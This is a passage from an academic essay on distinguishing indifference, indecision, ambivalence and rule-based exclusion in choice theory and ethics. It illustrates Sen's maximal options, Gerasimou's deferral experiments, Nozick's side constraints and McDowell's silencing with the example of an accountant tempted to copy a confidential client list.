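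| Accountant | £3 for copying | No payment | £3 for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (0) | Copies | Either | Leaves |
| Averse (−10) | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Undecided (−4 or 6) | Either | Either | Either |

Philosophers call the reasoning behind this table the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa gave a version of it in 1974 and Joseph Raz another in 1986. The accountant prefers neither copying the list nor leaving it. She prefers leaving it and gaining £3 to just leaving it, but she does not prefer leaving it and gaining £3 to copying it. She is therefore not indifferent between copying and leaving, because if she were, and her preferences were transitive, she would prefer leaving it and gaining £3 to copying it.

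An undecided person often sticks with whatever is already arranged. If nobody has asked the undecided accountant to copy the list, she may turn down £3 to copy it. If her manager has already put the copying in her diary, she may turn down £3 to cancel it. The averse accountant also refuses £3 to copy the list, but she would cancel the copying without being paid. An experimenter who offers a bonus only for copying will confuse indecision with aversion. Danan's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming complete tastes.

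Larger bonuses do end the indecision. Every function in the set favours copying when the bonus for copying is above £4, and every function favours leaving when the bonus for leaving is above £6. She has no preference in the £10 range between those points. The indifferent and averse accountants have no such range. The averse one starts copying when the payment rises above £10 and stops when it falls below £10.

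Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact rationality conditions under which strong and weak versions of such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the person's ranking is complete. The accountant's case suggests why. If her ranking were complete, copying would be level both with leaving the list and with leaving it for £3. But leaving it for £3 is better than just leaving it, so her ranking would be intransitive. If her ranking is incomplete, she can choose either copying or the £3 without choosing something she likes less than an available alternative.

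People may also ignore a small bonus because they barely notice it. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce modelled this by assuming that a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold. With a threshold of £4, an accountant who values copying and leaving the list equally would ignore a £3 bonus added to either option. But she would also fail to prefer £3 to nothing when she leaves the list uncopied in both cases, and most people would prefer the £3. A single threshold can't explain why the £3 matters in that comparison but not in the comparison with copying. A threshold that grows as comparisons get harder could explain it, but would be hard to distinguish from indecision.

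### Choices from several menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, look for the difference between indifference and indecision in an agent's choices across menus, where she may choose more than one option from each. They start from a version of Samuelson's weak axiom that allows for several chosen options. It requires her to choose an available option x from a menu if, for some option y that she chooses from that menu, she has also chosen x from a menu containing y. Eliaz and Ok propose a weaker condition, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, which requires her to choose x only if, for every option y that she chooses from the menu, she has also chosen x from some menu containing y.

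The accountant's three options show what the change permits.

| Menu | Indifferent | Averse | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy; leave | Both | Leave | Both |
| Leave; leave with £3 | Leave with £3 | Leave with £3 | Leave with £3 |
| Copy; leave with £3 | Leave with £3 | Leave with £3 | Both |
| All three | Leave with £3 | Leave with £3 | Copy; leave with £3 |

When all three options are available, the undecided accountant is willing to copy the list but not to leave it for nothing, even though she was willing to leave it for nothing when copying was the only alternative. The weak axiom forbids this combination, but the weaker axiom allows it because she has never chosen to leave the list for nothing when she could have been paid £3 to leave it. Eliaz and Ok take this reversal to reveal that she is undecided between copying the list and leaving it for nothing. If she were indifferent,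 she would choose both or reject both whenever both were on the menu.

Ok and Tserenjigmid describe the same pattern in choice frequencies. Their agent splits her choices evenly between x and y, and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. When all three are available, she chooses x half the time and y the other half. If indifference explained the even splits, she would value x the same as both y and z, even though she prefers y to z.

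The method can fail to distinguish indecision from indifference when no other option reveals the difference. Suppose the accountant can copy the list, leave it for £3 in coins, or leave it for £3 by bank transfer. She is indifferent between the two forms of payment and can't compare either with copying. She will then be willing to choose any option from any menu, as if she were indifferent among all three. Eliaz and Ok therefore restrict their result to what they call regular preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent can't compare, there is another that she ranks strictly above or below one of them and can't compare with the other. If the accountant could also leave the list for nothing, her preferences would be regular, because she ranks that option below either payment but can't compare it with copying.

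Three options are too few to show both indifference and indecision in one person. Gerasimou (2021) reports in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* that there are three incomplete transitive rankings of three options that contain an indifference, and none of them is regular. With four options, 54 of the 85 such rankings are regular, and with seven, about 83 per cent are.

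Maurício Ribeiro and Gil Riella later clarified that, when preferences are regular, an agent is indifferent between two options exactly when swapping one for the other in any menu would leave her other choices unchanged. The accountant could swap coins for a bank transfer, but she could not swap copying the list for leaving it, because the option of leaving it for £3 rules out leaving it for nothing and does not rule out copying it.

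Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes a best option, which is at least as good as everything else on the menu, from a maximal option, which no other option on the menu is better than. For the undecided accountant, copying the list and leaving it are both maximal, and neither is best. Sen applied the same distinction to Buridan's ass. If the ass could not rank the two bales, it had no best option, but either bale would have been maximal, and starving was worse than both.

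Sen's Theorem 5.4 converts maximal options into best ones. Take any ranking R, and define a new ranking R⁺ on which x is at least as good as y whenever R does not put y strictly above x. Every missing comparison in R becomes a tie in R⁺. For every menu S,

maximal options in S under R = best options in S under R⁺.

R⁺ is therefore an as-if preference. It matches every choice the undecided accountant would make, but represents her as indifferent. (Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 of the same paper give comparable results for agents who exclude options by rule.) Sen warned against mistaking R⁺ for the person's actual preference. Doing so would treat the accountant's inability to compare a client's privacy with her own advantage as a judgement that they are equal. Her R⁺ is also intransitive, since it ranks copying level with both leaving the list and leaving it for £3, but doesn't rank those two level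 with each other. Explaining her choices by indifference therefore requires giving up transitivity, which most economists would be reluctant to do.

Apparent indifference can also be redescribed as indecision. Gerasimou notes that whenever Eliaz and Ok's model explains someone's choices using ties, it can explain them equally well without ties, by treating her as undecided wherever she has no strict preference. The accountant who is happy with coins or a bank transfer might be unable to compare them. Her choices do not rule this out, though it seems far-fetched for two ways of receiving £3. So a reversal is good evidence of indecision, but a willingness to take either option is weaker evidence of indifference.

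### Letting people put off the choice

To get round this, Gerasimou lets people decline to choose. In his dominant-choice model, an agent chooses only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. When two options are both available, she chooses both or neither if she is indifferent between them, and neither if she is undecided. Replacing indifference with indecision now changes the prediction, because she would defer where she previously chose.

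The accountant's original choice is badly suited to this test, because putting off the decision leaves the list uncopied, just as refusing does. Gerasimou's experiment with gift cards avoids this problem. He analysed the choices of 135 people who could select "I'm not choosing now", as well as the 138 who had to choose something from each of the 50 menus. If he later drew a menu they had deferred on, they had to choose from it then, with no new information, and lost 30p of a £2.40 payment.

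Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three models: utility maximisation with ties allowed, undominated choice, and dominant choice. In undominated choice, which Eliaz and Ok study, an agent with incomplete preferences takes every option that nothing on the menu beats. For each menu, he scored how far the person's selection differed from the model's prediction. If a model predicts a and b, choosing a alone counts as half a mistake, and choosing only c counts as a whole one. He treated a model as a good fit if the person's total over the 50 menus was no more than 5. Among thousands of simulated people choosing at random, none scored below about 14 on any model.

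| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138) | Could defer (135) | Everyone (273) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) | 91 (33%) |
| Undominated choice | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 (27%) | 37 (14%) |
| No good fit | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) | 122 (45%) |

The summary that Gerasimou (2026) published with the data gives the same overall picture. The models explained about 55 per cent of people well, 33 per cent by utility maximisation and 22 per cent by incomplete preferences. He counted every tie between models as utility maximisation, so the 22 per cent is, if anything, too low. Of the 37 people who best fitted the dominant choice model, 30 had rankings that contained both indifference and indecision. This is the most direct evidence that one person can have both attitudes and that her choices can distinguish them.

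Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people chose between real goods and some could defer for a small cost. Those who could defer chose more consistently when they did choose, and dominant choice explained their behaviour better than standard utility maximisation. In Gerasimou's experiment, 17 of the 135 people who could defer made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 5 of the 138 who couldn't. Of those 17, 14 had deferred at least once. Forcing undecided people to choose seems to make some of their recorded choices arbitrary.

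The classifications are less stable than they appear in the table. Gerasimou also fitted the models separately to each person's first and last 25 decisions. Among people whose decisions a model fitted well, 50 of the 77 who had to choose had the same best model in both halves and overall. Only 15 of the 74 who could defer did, and another 17 moved from a model of incomplete preferences to utility maximisation. Some of them may have worked out what they wanted as they chose, in which case their indecision was real but temporary. Twenty-five decisions may also be too few to separate the models reliably.

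People can also defer because nothing on the menu is good enough. Gerasimou modelled this separately in a 2018 article, *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*. Here the agent has a complete ranking of the options and takes the best one if it meets a minimum standard. Otherwise she defers. We can distinguish her from an undecided agent by offering each option alone. Someone who can't decide between two job offers would accept either if it were the only one, whereas someone who finds both inadequate would turn down each. A new offer can also make an undecided person defer when she would otherwise have accepted a job, but it can never do this to someone who defers only because of her standard.

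The gift-card experiment had no menus with a single option. Gerasimou chose cards for popular shops, cafés and restaurants within walking distance so that everyone would probably want them, which makes it less likely that people deferred because no card met a minimum standard. Still, they deferred on about 12 per cent of menus with two options and only 4 per cent of menus with four. A minimum standard would produce this fall, because a longer menu is more likely to contain something good enough. Indecision between two mediocre options would also produce it, because a longer menu is more likely to contain something better than both.

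### Ambivalence

An option can also have a value of zero because the motives for and against it cancel out. Suppose one accountant has no interest in copying the client list and no scruples about it. Another would love to use the list to start her own practice, which counts for 8 in favour of copying, but her loyalty to the clients counts for 8 against. Only the first has no motive to act, but copying has an overall value of 0 for both. Either would therefore copy the list for a penny, and under the logit rule each would copy it half the time.

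Psychologists call the second accountant ambivalent. In 1972 Kalman Kaplan pointed out that a single scale from dislike to like puts ambivalent and indifferent people at the same midpoint. He proposed asking for the positive and negative ratings separately. If P is the strength of the positive rating and N that of the negative, his measure of ambivalence is

(P + N) − |P − N|.

The ambivalent accountant scores 16 and the indifferent one scores 0. In the 1990s, John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson developed the idea into a general theory of attitudes. They argued that positive and negative evaluation are partly separate processes, so both can be strong at once and neither is simply the absence of the other.

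Ambivalence also differs from indecision. The ambivalent accountant has weighed her ambition against her loyalty and found them equal, so a small bonus is enough to decide her choice, while the undecided accountant has not reached a conclusion. Strong conflict may well cause indecision, but someone can also be undecided because she has barely thought about the options.

Hesitation may be a sign of ambivalence, but it can have other causes. In Gerasimou's experiment, people who had to choose took 5.8 seconds on average when they picked one of two gift-card pairs, and 7.6 seconds when they picked both. The longer time might reflect a harder comparison, or just the extra click. Changing one of the motives is more informative. If the ambivalent accountant gives up her plan to start a practice, only her loyalty remains, the value of copying falls to −8, and she will refuse £5 to copy the list.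 The indifferent accountant never had such a plan, and she will still copy it for a penny.

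## The view that a forbidden action is excluded before options are compared

The tests in the last section all assume that an agent compares the options on her menu, even if she can't reach a ranking. The excluding accountant never compares copying the list with anything, because her rule against copying confidential material rules that out before she compares her options. Some philosophers and economists think people ordinarily treat forbidden actions this way. They argue that giving such an action a value, even a very low one, misdescribes what the rule does.

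### Side constraints

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud. He claimed that individuals have rights, which he understood as "moral side constraints upon what we may do". The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) explains the idea with the example of someone who has no other beings around her and could do anything the laws of physics allowed. Morality begins to limit her when her actions affect others. A side constraint limits how she may pursue her goals, whatever they are, even if respect for rights is not one of them.

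Nozick contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise violations of rights. Suppose that five of the accountant's colleagues are each about to copy a confidential list. She can stop all five only by copying one herself and showing her manager how easy it is. If each violation has a value of −10, the total is −10 if she copies the list and −50 if she doesn't. Someone who wanted to minimise violations would copy it. A side constraint forbids her to copy it, even though there will then be five violations instead of one.

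A larger penalty does not make copying the worse option. At −1,000 per violation, copying totals −1,000 and not copying totals −5,000, because the penalty applies to the violations she would prevent as well as to the one she would commit. Nozick preferred constraints because people are separate. The client whose list she copies gains nothing from the protection of the other five, and she would be using him for their benefit. Nozick left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe.

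### Exclusionary reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described how reasons can be excluded. A first-order reason is a reason for or against doing something. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain first-order reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Ann hears late in the evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She refuses because she is too tired to trust her own judgement, not because she has decided the investment is bad. Her tiredness is an exclusionary reason not to act on her view of the investment's merits.

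Suppose an accountant's ambition to start her own practice counts for 8 in favour of copying the client list, and her loyalty to the clients counts for 3 against. If she weighs the two, copying has a net value of 5. If her duty of confidentiality excludes personal advantage as a reason, only her loyalty remains, so copying has a value of −3 and she does not copy the list. She would make the same choice even if her ambition counted for 80, because an exclusionary reason is not weighed against the reasons it excludes.

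Raz thought that exclusionary reasons usually have a limited scope. If copying the list would help the police to stop someone stealing from the clients, the accountant's duty might not exclude that reason. If it counts for 20, copying has a value of 17 and she copies the list. An accountant under a side constraint against copying would leave it in both cases, since the constraint applies to the action whatever the reasons for it. For Raz, her ambition also remains a genuine reason to copy the list, although she should not act on it. (John McDowell thought that for a virtuous person such a consideration would stop being a reason at all.)

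Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, proposed in the 1980s that exclusion is an extreme case of a more common practice, in which people have a reason to give other reasons more or less weight. To exclude a reason is to give it a weight of zero. If the duty of confidentiality only reduced the accountant's ambition to a quarter of its strength, its weight would fall from 8 to 2, and copying would have a value of −1. But if her ambition counted for 80, it would still count for 20, and she would copy the list. A duty that reduces the weight of a reason can therefore produce the same refusal as one that excludes it, until the temptation becomes large enough.

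### Sen's permissibility function

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, which separated best options from maximal ones, also models exclusion with a permissibility function K that takes each menu S and returns the permitted set K(S). The agent chooses a maximal option from K(S), meaning one that no other permitted option beats in her ranking R. Unlike a budget, which also removes options from a menu, K represents constraints that the agent imposes on herself.

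Suppose the accountant can copy the list, leave it and carry on working, or take a day off. Her rule gives

K({copy, leave, day off}) = {leave, day off},

and she takes the day off because she prefers it to working. Where R puts copying has no effect on this choice. She might find copying repellent, or she might want to do it more than anything else on the menu.

Sen asked whether an economist could reproduce such choices without K, by using a different ranking of the whole menu. His Theorem 6.1 says that this is always possible for a single menu. Write M(T, R) for the maximal options in a set T under a ranking R. For any menu S with at least one permitted option, there is a ranking R\* such that

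M(K(S), R) = M(S, R\*).

To prove this, let R\* agree with R among the permitted options and rank every permitted option strictly above every forbidden one. If an option is maximal in K(S) under R, no permitted or forbidden option beats it under R\*, so it is maximal in S under R\*. Conversely, a forbidden option cannot be maximal under R\*, because every permitted option beats it. A permitted option that loses to another permitted option under R still loses to it under R\*. The two sets of maximal options are therefore the same.

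R\* is an as-if preference. It ranks the accountant's day off first, working second and copying the list last, even if she would most like to copy it. A utility function built from R\* would give copying a lower value than leaving the list alone, and so would represent her as averse to something that attracts her.

Theorem 6.2 says that this construction cannot always be extended to every menu at once. For some permissibility functions, no single ranking reproduces the choices from all menus. Sen's proof uses three options and two menus:

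K({x, y, z}) = {y} and K({y, z}) = {z}.

Since only one option is permitted on each menu, the agent takes y from {x, y, z} and z from {y, z}. Suppose one ranking R′ reproduced both choices. Then y is not maximal in {y, z}, so z, the only other option, must rank above it. But z is also in {x, y, z}, so y is not maximal there either, which contradicts the agent's choice of y from that menu. The proof does not require R′ to be complete or transitive, so allowing indecision or cycles would not avoid the result.

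A rule of politeness can lead to the same two choices. Let x, y and z be a large, a medium and a small slice of cake at an office party, and suppose that the accountant likes cake but never takes the largest slice on the plate. When all three are there, she may take the medium or the small slice, and she takes the medium. If someone has already taken the large slice, the medium one is the largest left, so she takes the small one. Her taste for cake and the rule are the same in both cases, but the rule forbids a different slice.

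### Actions that are always forbidden

The accountant's rule against copying confidential lists does not work like this, since it forbids copying whatever else is on the menu. Sen's theorems do not single out this case, but a short derivation from his definitions covers it. Let F be a fixed set of forbidden options. It includes every option that involves copying the list, such as copying it for £5. Then K(S) is simply S with the members of F removed. Define one ranking for all menus, R′, which agrees with R among permitted options, agrees with R among forbidden options, and puts every permitted option above every forbidden one. The proof of Theorem 6.1 then works for every menu that contains a permitted option, using the same R′ each time. So

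M(K(S), R) = M(S, R′)

for all those menus, and the contradiction in Theorem 6.2 cannot arise.

The excluding accountant and the lexical accountant therefore make the same choices whenever a permitted option is available. We cannot tell them apart by their choices in these cases, however many we observe and however large the payments offered.

The two models give different results when every available option is forbidden. Suppose the accountant has rules against copying confidential lists and against breaking promises, but has promised a client a copy of the list. She must either copy it or break her promise. K(S) is now empty, so the excluding accountant has nothing to choose from. Under R′, the lexical accountant still has a best option. If her original ranking puts copying at −10 and breaking the promise at −4, she breaks the promise.

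A defender of exclusion could add an order of priority among the rules, or a second stage in which the agent drops her rules and takes the least bad option. With that second stage, she would make the same choice as the lexical accountant even in this case. The defender could also say that sometimes no option is permissible, and that a theory which always gives an answer obscures this. But an agent who can always do nothing, and whose rules never forbid doing nothing, will never face an empty permitted set. The promise removes that guarantee by making abstaining a violation too.

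### Values that depend on the agent

The fixed ranking R′ describes one person's choices. Many philosophers have wanted a similar ranking for whole moral theories, including Nozick's. Consequentialism is the view that an action is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize another theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that, combined with consequentialism, implies that the same actions are right as under that theory.

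James Dreier described the main strategy in 1993. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, we give broken promises a negative weight that has priority over everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general method, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every available forbidden act. Sen's proof of Theorem 6.1 uses the same construction for a single person and menu.

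The case of the five colleagues shows why the ranking also has to depend on who is choosing. If a copied list counts as equally bad whoever copies it, five copied lists are worse than one. Dreier and Douglas Portmore therefore let each agent have her own ranking of outcomes. The accountant can rank copying one list herself below her colleagues copying five, while a bystander ranks these outcomes the other way round. Such values are called agent-relative.

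Suppose the accountant assigns a value of −100 in her ranking to a list she copies and −10 to a list anyone else copies.

| What copying one list now would prevent | Copy | Leave | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five colleagues copying one list each | −100 | −50 | Leave |
| Eleven colleagues copying one list each | −100 | −110 | Copy |
| The accountant copying five lists herself next week | −100 | −500 | Copy |

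An absolute side constraint requires her to leave the list in all three cases, but the numbers give that result only in the first. In the second, eleven violations by other people outweigh one of hers. An infinite or lexical penalty would prevent this. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes how an absolute constraint against lying can be restated by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies, although infinite values cause trouble once risk is involved. In the third case, all the violations are hers, so the values must also depend on time to match the constraint, with a list she copies today counting for more than one she would copy next week. If today's counts for −100 and next week's for −10 each, leaving the list is ahead by 50.

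Nozick had called this manoeuvre gimmicky. He did not deny that someone could write a constraint as a goal by giving infinite weight to "my" violations, but he thought a careful definition of a constraint should rule out such translations. This charge does not trouble Dreier, because he thinks the two formulations express the same moral view, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Portmore wants the translation to have independent support. He thinks that what an agent ought to do depends on which outcome she ought to prefer, and that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. On his view, the accountant therefore has a reason to prefer her colleagues breaking their promises to clients over her breaking her own, and she would have this reason even if nobody were trying to consequentialize anything.

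Others object that Portmore reverses the order of explanation. W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. Christopher Howard argued in 2021 that a consequentialized constraint gives the agent a self-indulgent concern with her own moral purity, when the real reason not to wrong someone is that person's value. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that a reason can have both sources. The client's value as a person may give the accountant a duty to prefer an outcome in which she doesn't use him, and that preference may then explain why copying is wrong. This reply shows that agent-relative values need not be self-indulgent, but not that the accountant needs the intermediate preference, since she could refuse to copy the list simply because of the client's claim on her.

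Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that constraints don't need agent-relative values, because a theory can contain them without telling each agent to be specially concerned with her own violations. Kieran Setiya later defended a related view, on which bystanders should also prefer that nobody kill one person to save five. In the accountant's case, everyone would assign a value lower than −50, say −60, to the copying of a list to prevent other copying. Everyone could then share a ranking in which leaving the list alone is better, even though more lists end up copied.

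### Brown's limits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories cannot be consequentialized by any ranking of outcomes. He treats an outcome as a whole possible world, including the act itself. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes on which the acts the theory permits are always exactly those with the best outcomes. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions.

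| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | The same outcomes are permitted whoever is choosing | Nozick's side constraints |
| No moral dilemmas | Every menu has a permitted option | Absolute rules that can conflict |
| Dominance | If x is permitted and y forbidden on one menu, y is forbidden on every menu that contains x | Never taking the largest slice |

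Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether the accountant or her colleague copies a list. A side constraint requires each of them to choose the outcome in which the other does it, which violates agent neutrality. To allow for agent-relative values, Brown considers a ranking of pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a person. Such a ranking can reproduce the constraint's verdicts, but many others can do so equally well, because nobody ever chooses between an outcome from her own position and an outcome from someone else's. For example, adding 50 to all of the colleague's values and none of the accountant's would not change what either of them chooses. So there is no longer a single ranking that everyone ought to maximise.

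Brown concludes only that agent-relative theories give different people different things to maximise, not that they are incoherent. His objection therefore works against anyone who wants to keep "the good" as one thing that we should all promote. It is much weaker against the claim that a utility function can represent the accountant's side constraint, because her column of values is enough to reproduce her choices.

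Moral dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. When the accountant's promise conflicts with her rule about copying, a theory that treats both as absolute implies that whatever she does is wrong. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a best one, so it can't represent every option as wrong. Dreier responds that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible. Martin Peterson proposed a cyclical ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option is worse than some other. But the accountant has only two options, so a cycle would have to rank copying strictly above leaving the list and leaving it strictly above copying.

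One could also say that the accountant can't compare the two options. Neither would then be best, and a theory that permits only best options would permit nothing. Brown rejects this because he thinks an option counts as one of the best if nothing is better than it. In his example, someone promises to show a friend one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is neither more nor less impressive than the cathedral, nor equally impressive, the friend has no grounds for complaint. On this view, the undecided accountant may take either option, whereas an accountant in a moral dilemma may take neither, so indecision can't be used to model a dilemma.

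Dominance fails for Sen's two menus. The agent may take y but not z from {x, y, z}, yet she may take z from {y, z}. Brown finds the same pattern in theories that have nothing to do with manners. Suppose an act is permitted if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best available act would. If the available acts produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the act that produces 80 is forbidden. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold drops to 80 and the same act becomes permissible. The act that produces 100 is permitted on both menus. One could let the value of an outcome depend on the menu, but Brown again objects that many rankings would then fit equally well.

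### Describing the options more fully

Some economists and philosophers doubt that choices like the one about the cake show menu dependence. In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) argues that Sen's examples leave out features of the options that matter to the person choosing. Taking the medium slice when a larger one is on the plate is a different option from taking it when it is the largest. The first plate, with three slices, and the second, with two, therefore offer five options instead of three, and none of them appears on both menus. The accountant can then rank "the middle slice of three" above "the smallest of three", and "the smaller of two" above "the larger of two", without any choice contradicting another.

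This risks making consistency too easy. If we describe every option by its whole menu, nobody ever faces the same option on two menus, so no pattern of choice can be inconsistent. In 1991 John Broome proposed limiting such redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Neumann's limit is that a description should include the non-normative features a person needs to apply her decision rules, but not the norm itself. For example, "the largest slice on the plate" would be acceptable, since anyone can check it with a ruler, but "the greedy slice" would not.

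By this standard, the accountant's options could include "copying a list marked confidential", and a ranking could put every such option below leaving the list. Neumann's method therefore works for her rule as well as for the cake, again providing a ranking that reproduces the choices. Ten years earlier, Sen had accepted that such rankings can be constructed, but had argued that formal equivalence doesn't settle what someone's motives are or how she decides. A person who obeys a rule and a person who likes the results of obeying it may do the same thing for different reasons. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen goes further and argues that people can follow rules that take them beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others.

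Sen is right that the equivalence leaves out the difference in motive, and economists should care about that difference because it affects what people will do. Suppose the clients publish their list, so that the accountant's rule no longer covers it. If she had excluded copying despite wanting to do it, she will now copy the list, because her original ranking R put copying above leaving it. If she had left it because copying is tedious, publication gives her no reason to change her mind. The as-if ranking R′ puts copying below leaving in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when the rule lapses. A fuller description could rank published and unpublished lists differently, but someone would have to know about the rule to know that publication mattered.

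### Norms and limited attention

Later economists built models that keep a rule or a limit on attention separate from the agent's ranking of options. In Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's 2009 model, a norm lists which options are forbidden on which menus, and the agent chooses the best permitted option. An observer who knows the norm can infer that the agent ranks her choice at least as high as the other permitted options, but cannot infer how she ranks it against the forbidden ones.

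At the party, the accountant's choice of the medium slice over the small one shows that she likes it at least as much. It doesn't show how she ranks the large slice, because the norm forbade her to take it. When she later takes the small slice, it is the only one the norm permits, so that choice reveals no preference. The two choices therefore don't contradict each other, and there is no need to redescribe the slices. Her refusal to copy the list likewise doesn't reveal whether she likes copying, whereas under Samuelson's rule it would show that she prefers not to copy it.

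All of this depends on knowing the norm in advance. If an observer could invent a norm for each menu, he could say that it forbade everything the agent did not choose, and every record of choices would fit. He therefore needs independent evidence of the norm, such as a professional code, what the agent says about her reasons, or how other people in her position behave.

Someone may also leave an action alone because it never occurred to her. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay model an agent who notices some of the options on a menu and takes the best of those. Write Γ(S) for the options she notices on menu S. They assume that removing an option she had not noticed makes no difference to which of the others she notices:

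if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S).

Under this assumption, if removing an option changes what someone chooses, she must have noticed it and liked it less than what she chose when it was available. If removing it changes nothing, the observer can't tell from this whether she overlooked it or noticed it and liked it less.

This test gives the wrong result when applied to the accountant's rule about cake. Removing the large slice changes her choice from the medium slice to the small one. The attention model therefore implies that she noticed the large slice and liked it less than the medium one. In fact she would have liked it more, but she excluded it. Her rule violates the assumption about Γ because removing the largest slice changes which of the others is forbidden. Under the model, removing an unnoticed option cannot have that effect.

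The rule against copying the list satisfies the assumption, since removing a permanently forbidden option does not change the set of permitted options. Removing the option to copy would not change the choice of an accountant who excludes it, one who has never thought of it, or one who is averse to it. The accountant who had never thought of copying the list might do so once a colleague mentioned it, and the averse one would do so for more than £10. The accountant who excludes copying would refuse in both cases.

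## The view that a virtuous person gives temptation no weight

An accountant who excludes copying before she compares her options may still badly want to do it. She might keep to her rule easily, or she might struggle. Aristotle thought that a person who had to struggle fell short of virtue, and some modern philosophers have concluded that a virtuous person does not weigh the attractions of wrongdoing.

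### Self-control and virtue

Aristotle distinguished self-control, which translators often call continence, from temperance. A self-controlled person wants to do something she judges she shouldn't, and resists. A temperate person doesn't want to do it. Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, describes two people who don't eat a piece of chocolate, one because she overrides a strong desire for it and the other because she has no such desire at the time. Aristotle applied the contrast to pleasures like those of food, drink and sex, but modern philosophers often extend it to courage, honesty and the other virtues. Liberti (2022), in *Virtue and Continence*, explains that Aristotle also distinguished self-control from stubbornness, since a self-controlled person resists her appetites but still listens to reason, while a stubborn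 person sticks blindly to the wrong reasons.

Suppose a self-controlled accountant would like to start her own practice, so she feels a pull of 6 towards copying the client list, and she has a resistance of 10. Copying has a value of 6 − 10 = −4, so she leaves the list alone. If someone offered her £6 to copy it, and each pound added 1 to the pull, the pull would be 12 and she would copy it.

We can't tell from the value of −4 that the accountant had to resist anything. If she felt a pull of 6 and a resistance of 16, copying would have a value of −10 for her, the same as for a colleague with no pull and a resistance of 10. Both would have a compensation price of £10. Kaplan's measure of ambivalence would be 12 for the accountant and 0 for her colleague. But a utility function keeps only the difference between pull and resistance, so it leaves out the contrast that interested Aristotle.

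### McDowell's argument

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell defends Socrates' claim that virtue is knowledge. On his view, a kind person reliably notices what kindness requires, and noticing it fully explains why she does it. One objection is that someone else could notice the same thing and not act on it, so virtue must include something besides knowledge. McDowell replies, following Aristotle, that the other person doesn't see the situation in quite the same way, because a desire to do something else clouds her view.

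Suppose a soldier must hold a position under fire. According to McDowell, if the soldier is courageous, he sees the danger as no reason at all to run, because the requirement to stay silences that reason instead of outweighing it. He still knows about the danger and cares about his survival, and on another day the same danger would be a good reason to leave.

McDowell argues for this view by supposing the opposite, that a courageous soldier weighs the danger against the reasons to stay and decides that the reasons to stay are better. McDowell sees nothing to stop us picturing this soldier as feeling an inclination to run that is as strong as the weight he gives to the danger. But a soldier who feels that inclination and overcomes it is merely self-controlled. So if virtuous people weigh temptations, the distinction between virtue and self-control disappears.

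Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, reports another of McDowell's arguments. If someone had weighed her reasons for copying the list and judged against it, the weighing would already have used up their force, and it would be hard to explain why she still felt tempted. This argument is less persuasive, because people often decide on balance against a second slice of cake and still want it.

We can write the idea of silencing as a formula. Let a be the attraction of copying, t the payment for it, r the strength of the accountant's reasons against it, and w the weight that she gives to the attraction and the payment. The value of copying is

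V = w(a + t) − r.

If she weighs everything, w is 1. If her duty of confidentiality silences the temptation, w is 0, so V is −r whatever anyone offers her.

| Accountant | No payment | £6 for copying | £600 for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 6 | 600 |
| Averse, with no pull | −10 | −4 | 590 |
| Self-controlled | −4 | 2 | 596 |
| Virtuous, on McDowell's view | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Raz's exclusionary reasons also remove considerations from the weighing, although Raz thought that an excluded reason was still a reason. McDowell confines silencing to situations where virtue clearly requires something, so an accountant choosing between two honest jobs can weigh the salaries as anyone else would.

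### Zero weight and zero value

A person can give a temptation zero weight and still give the act a negative value. The temptation to copy the list counts for 0 with the virtuous accountant, so she has no motive to copy it. She also has reasons against copying, which give her a motive not to and give the act a value of −10. Copying has a value of 0 only for the indifferent accountant.

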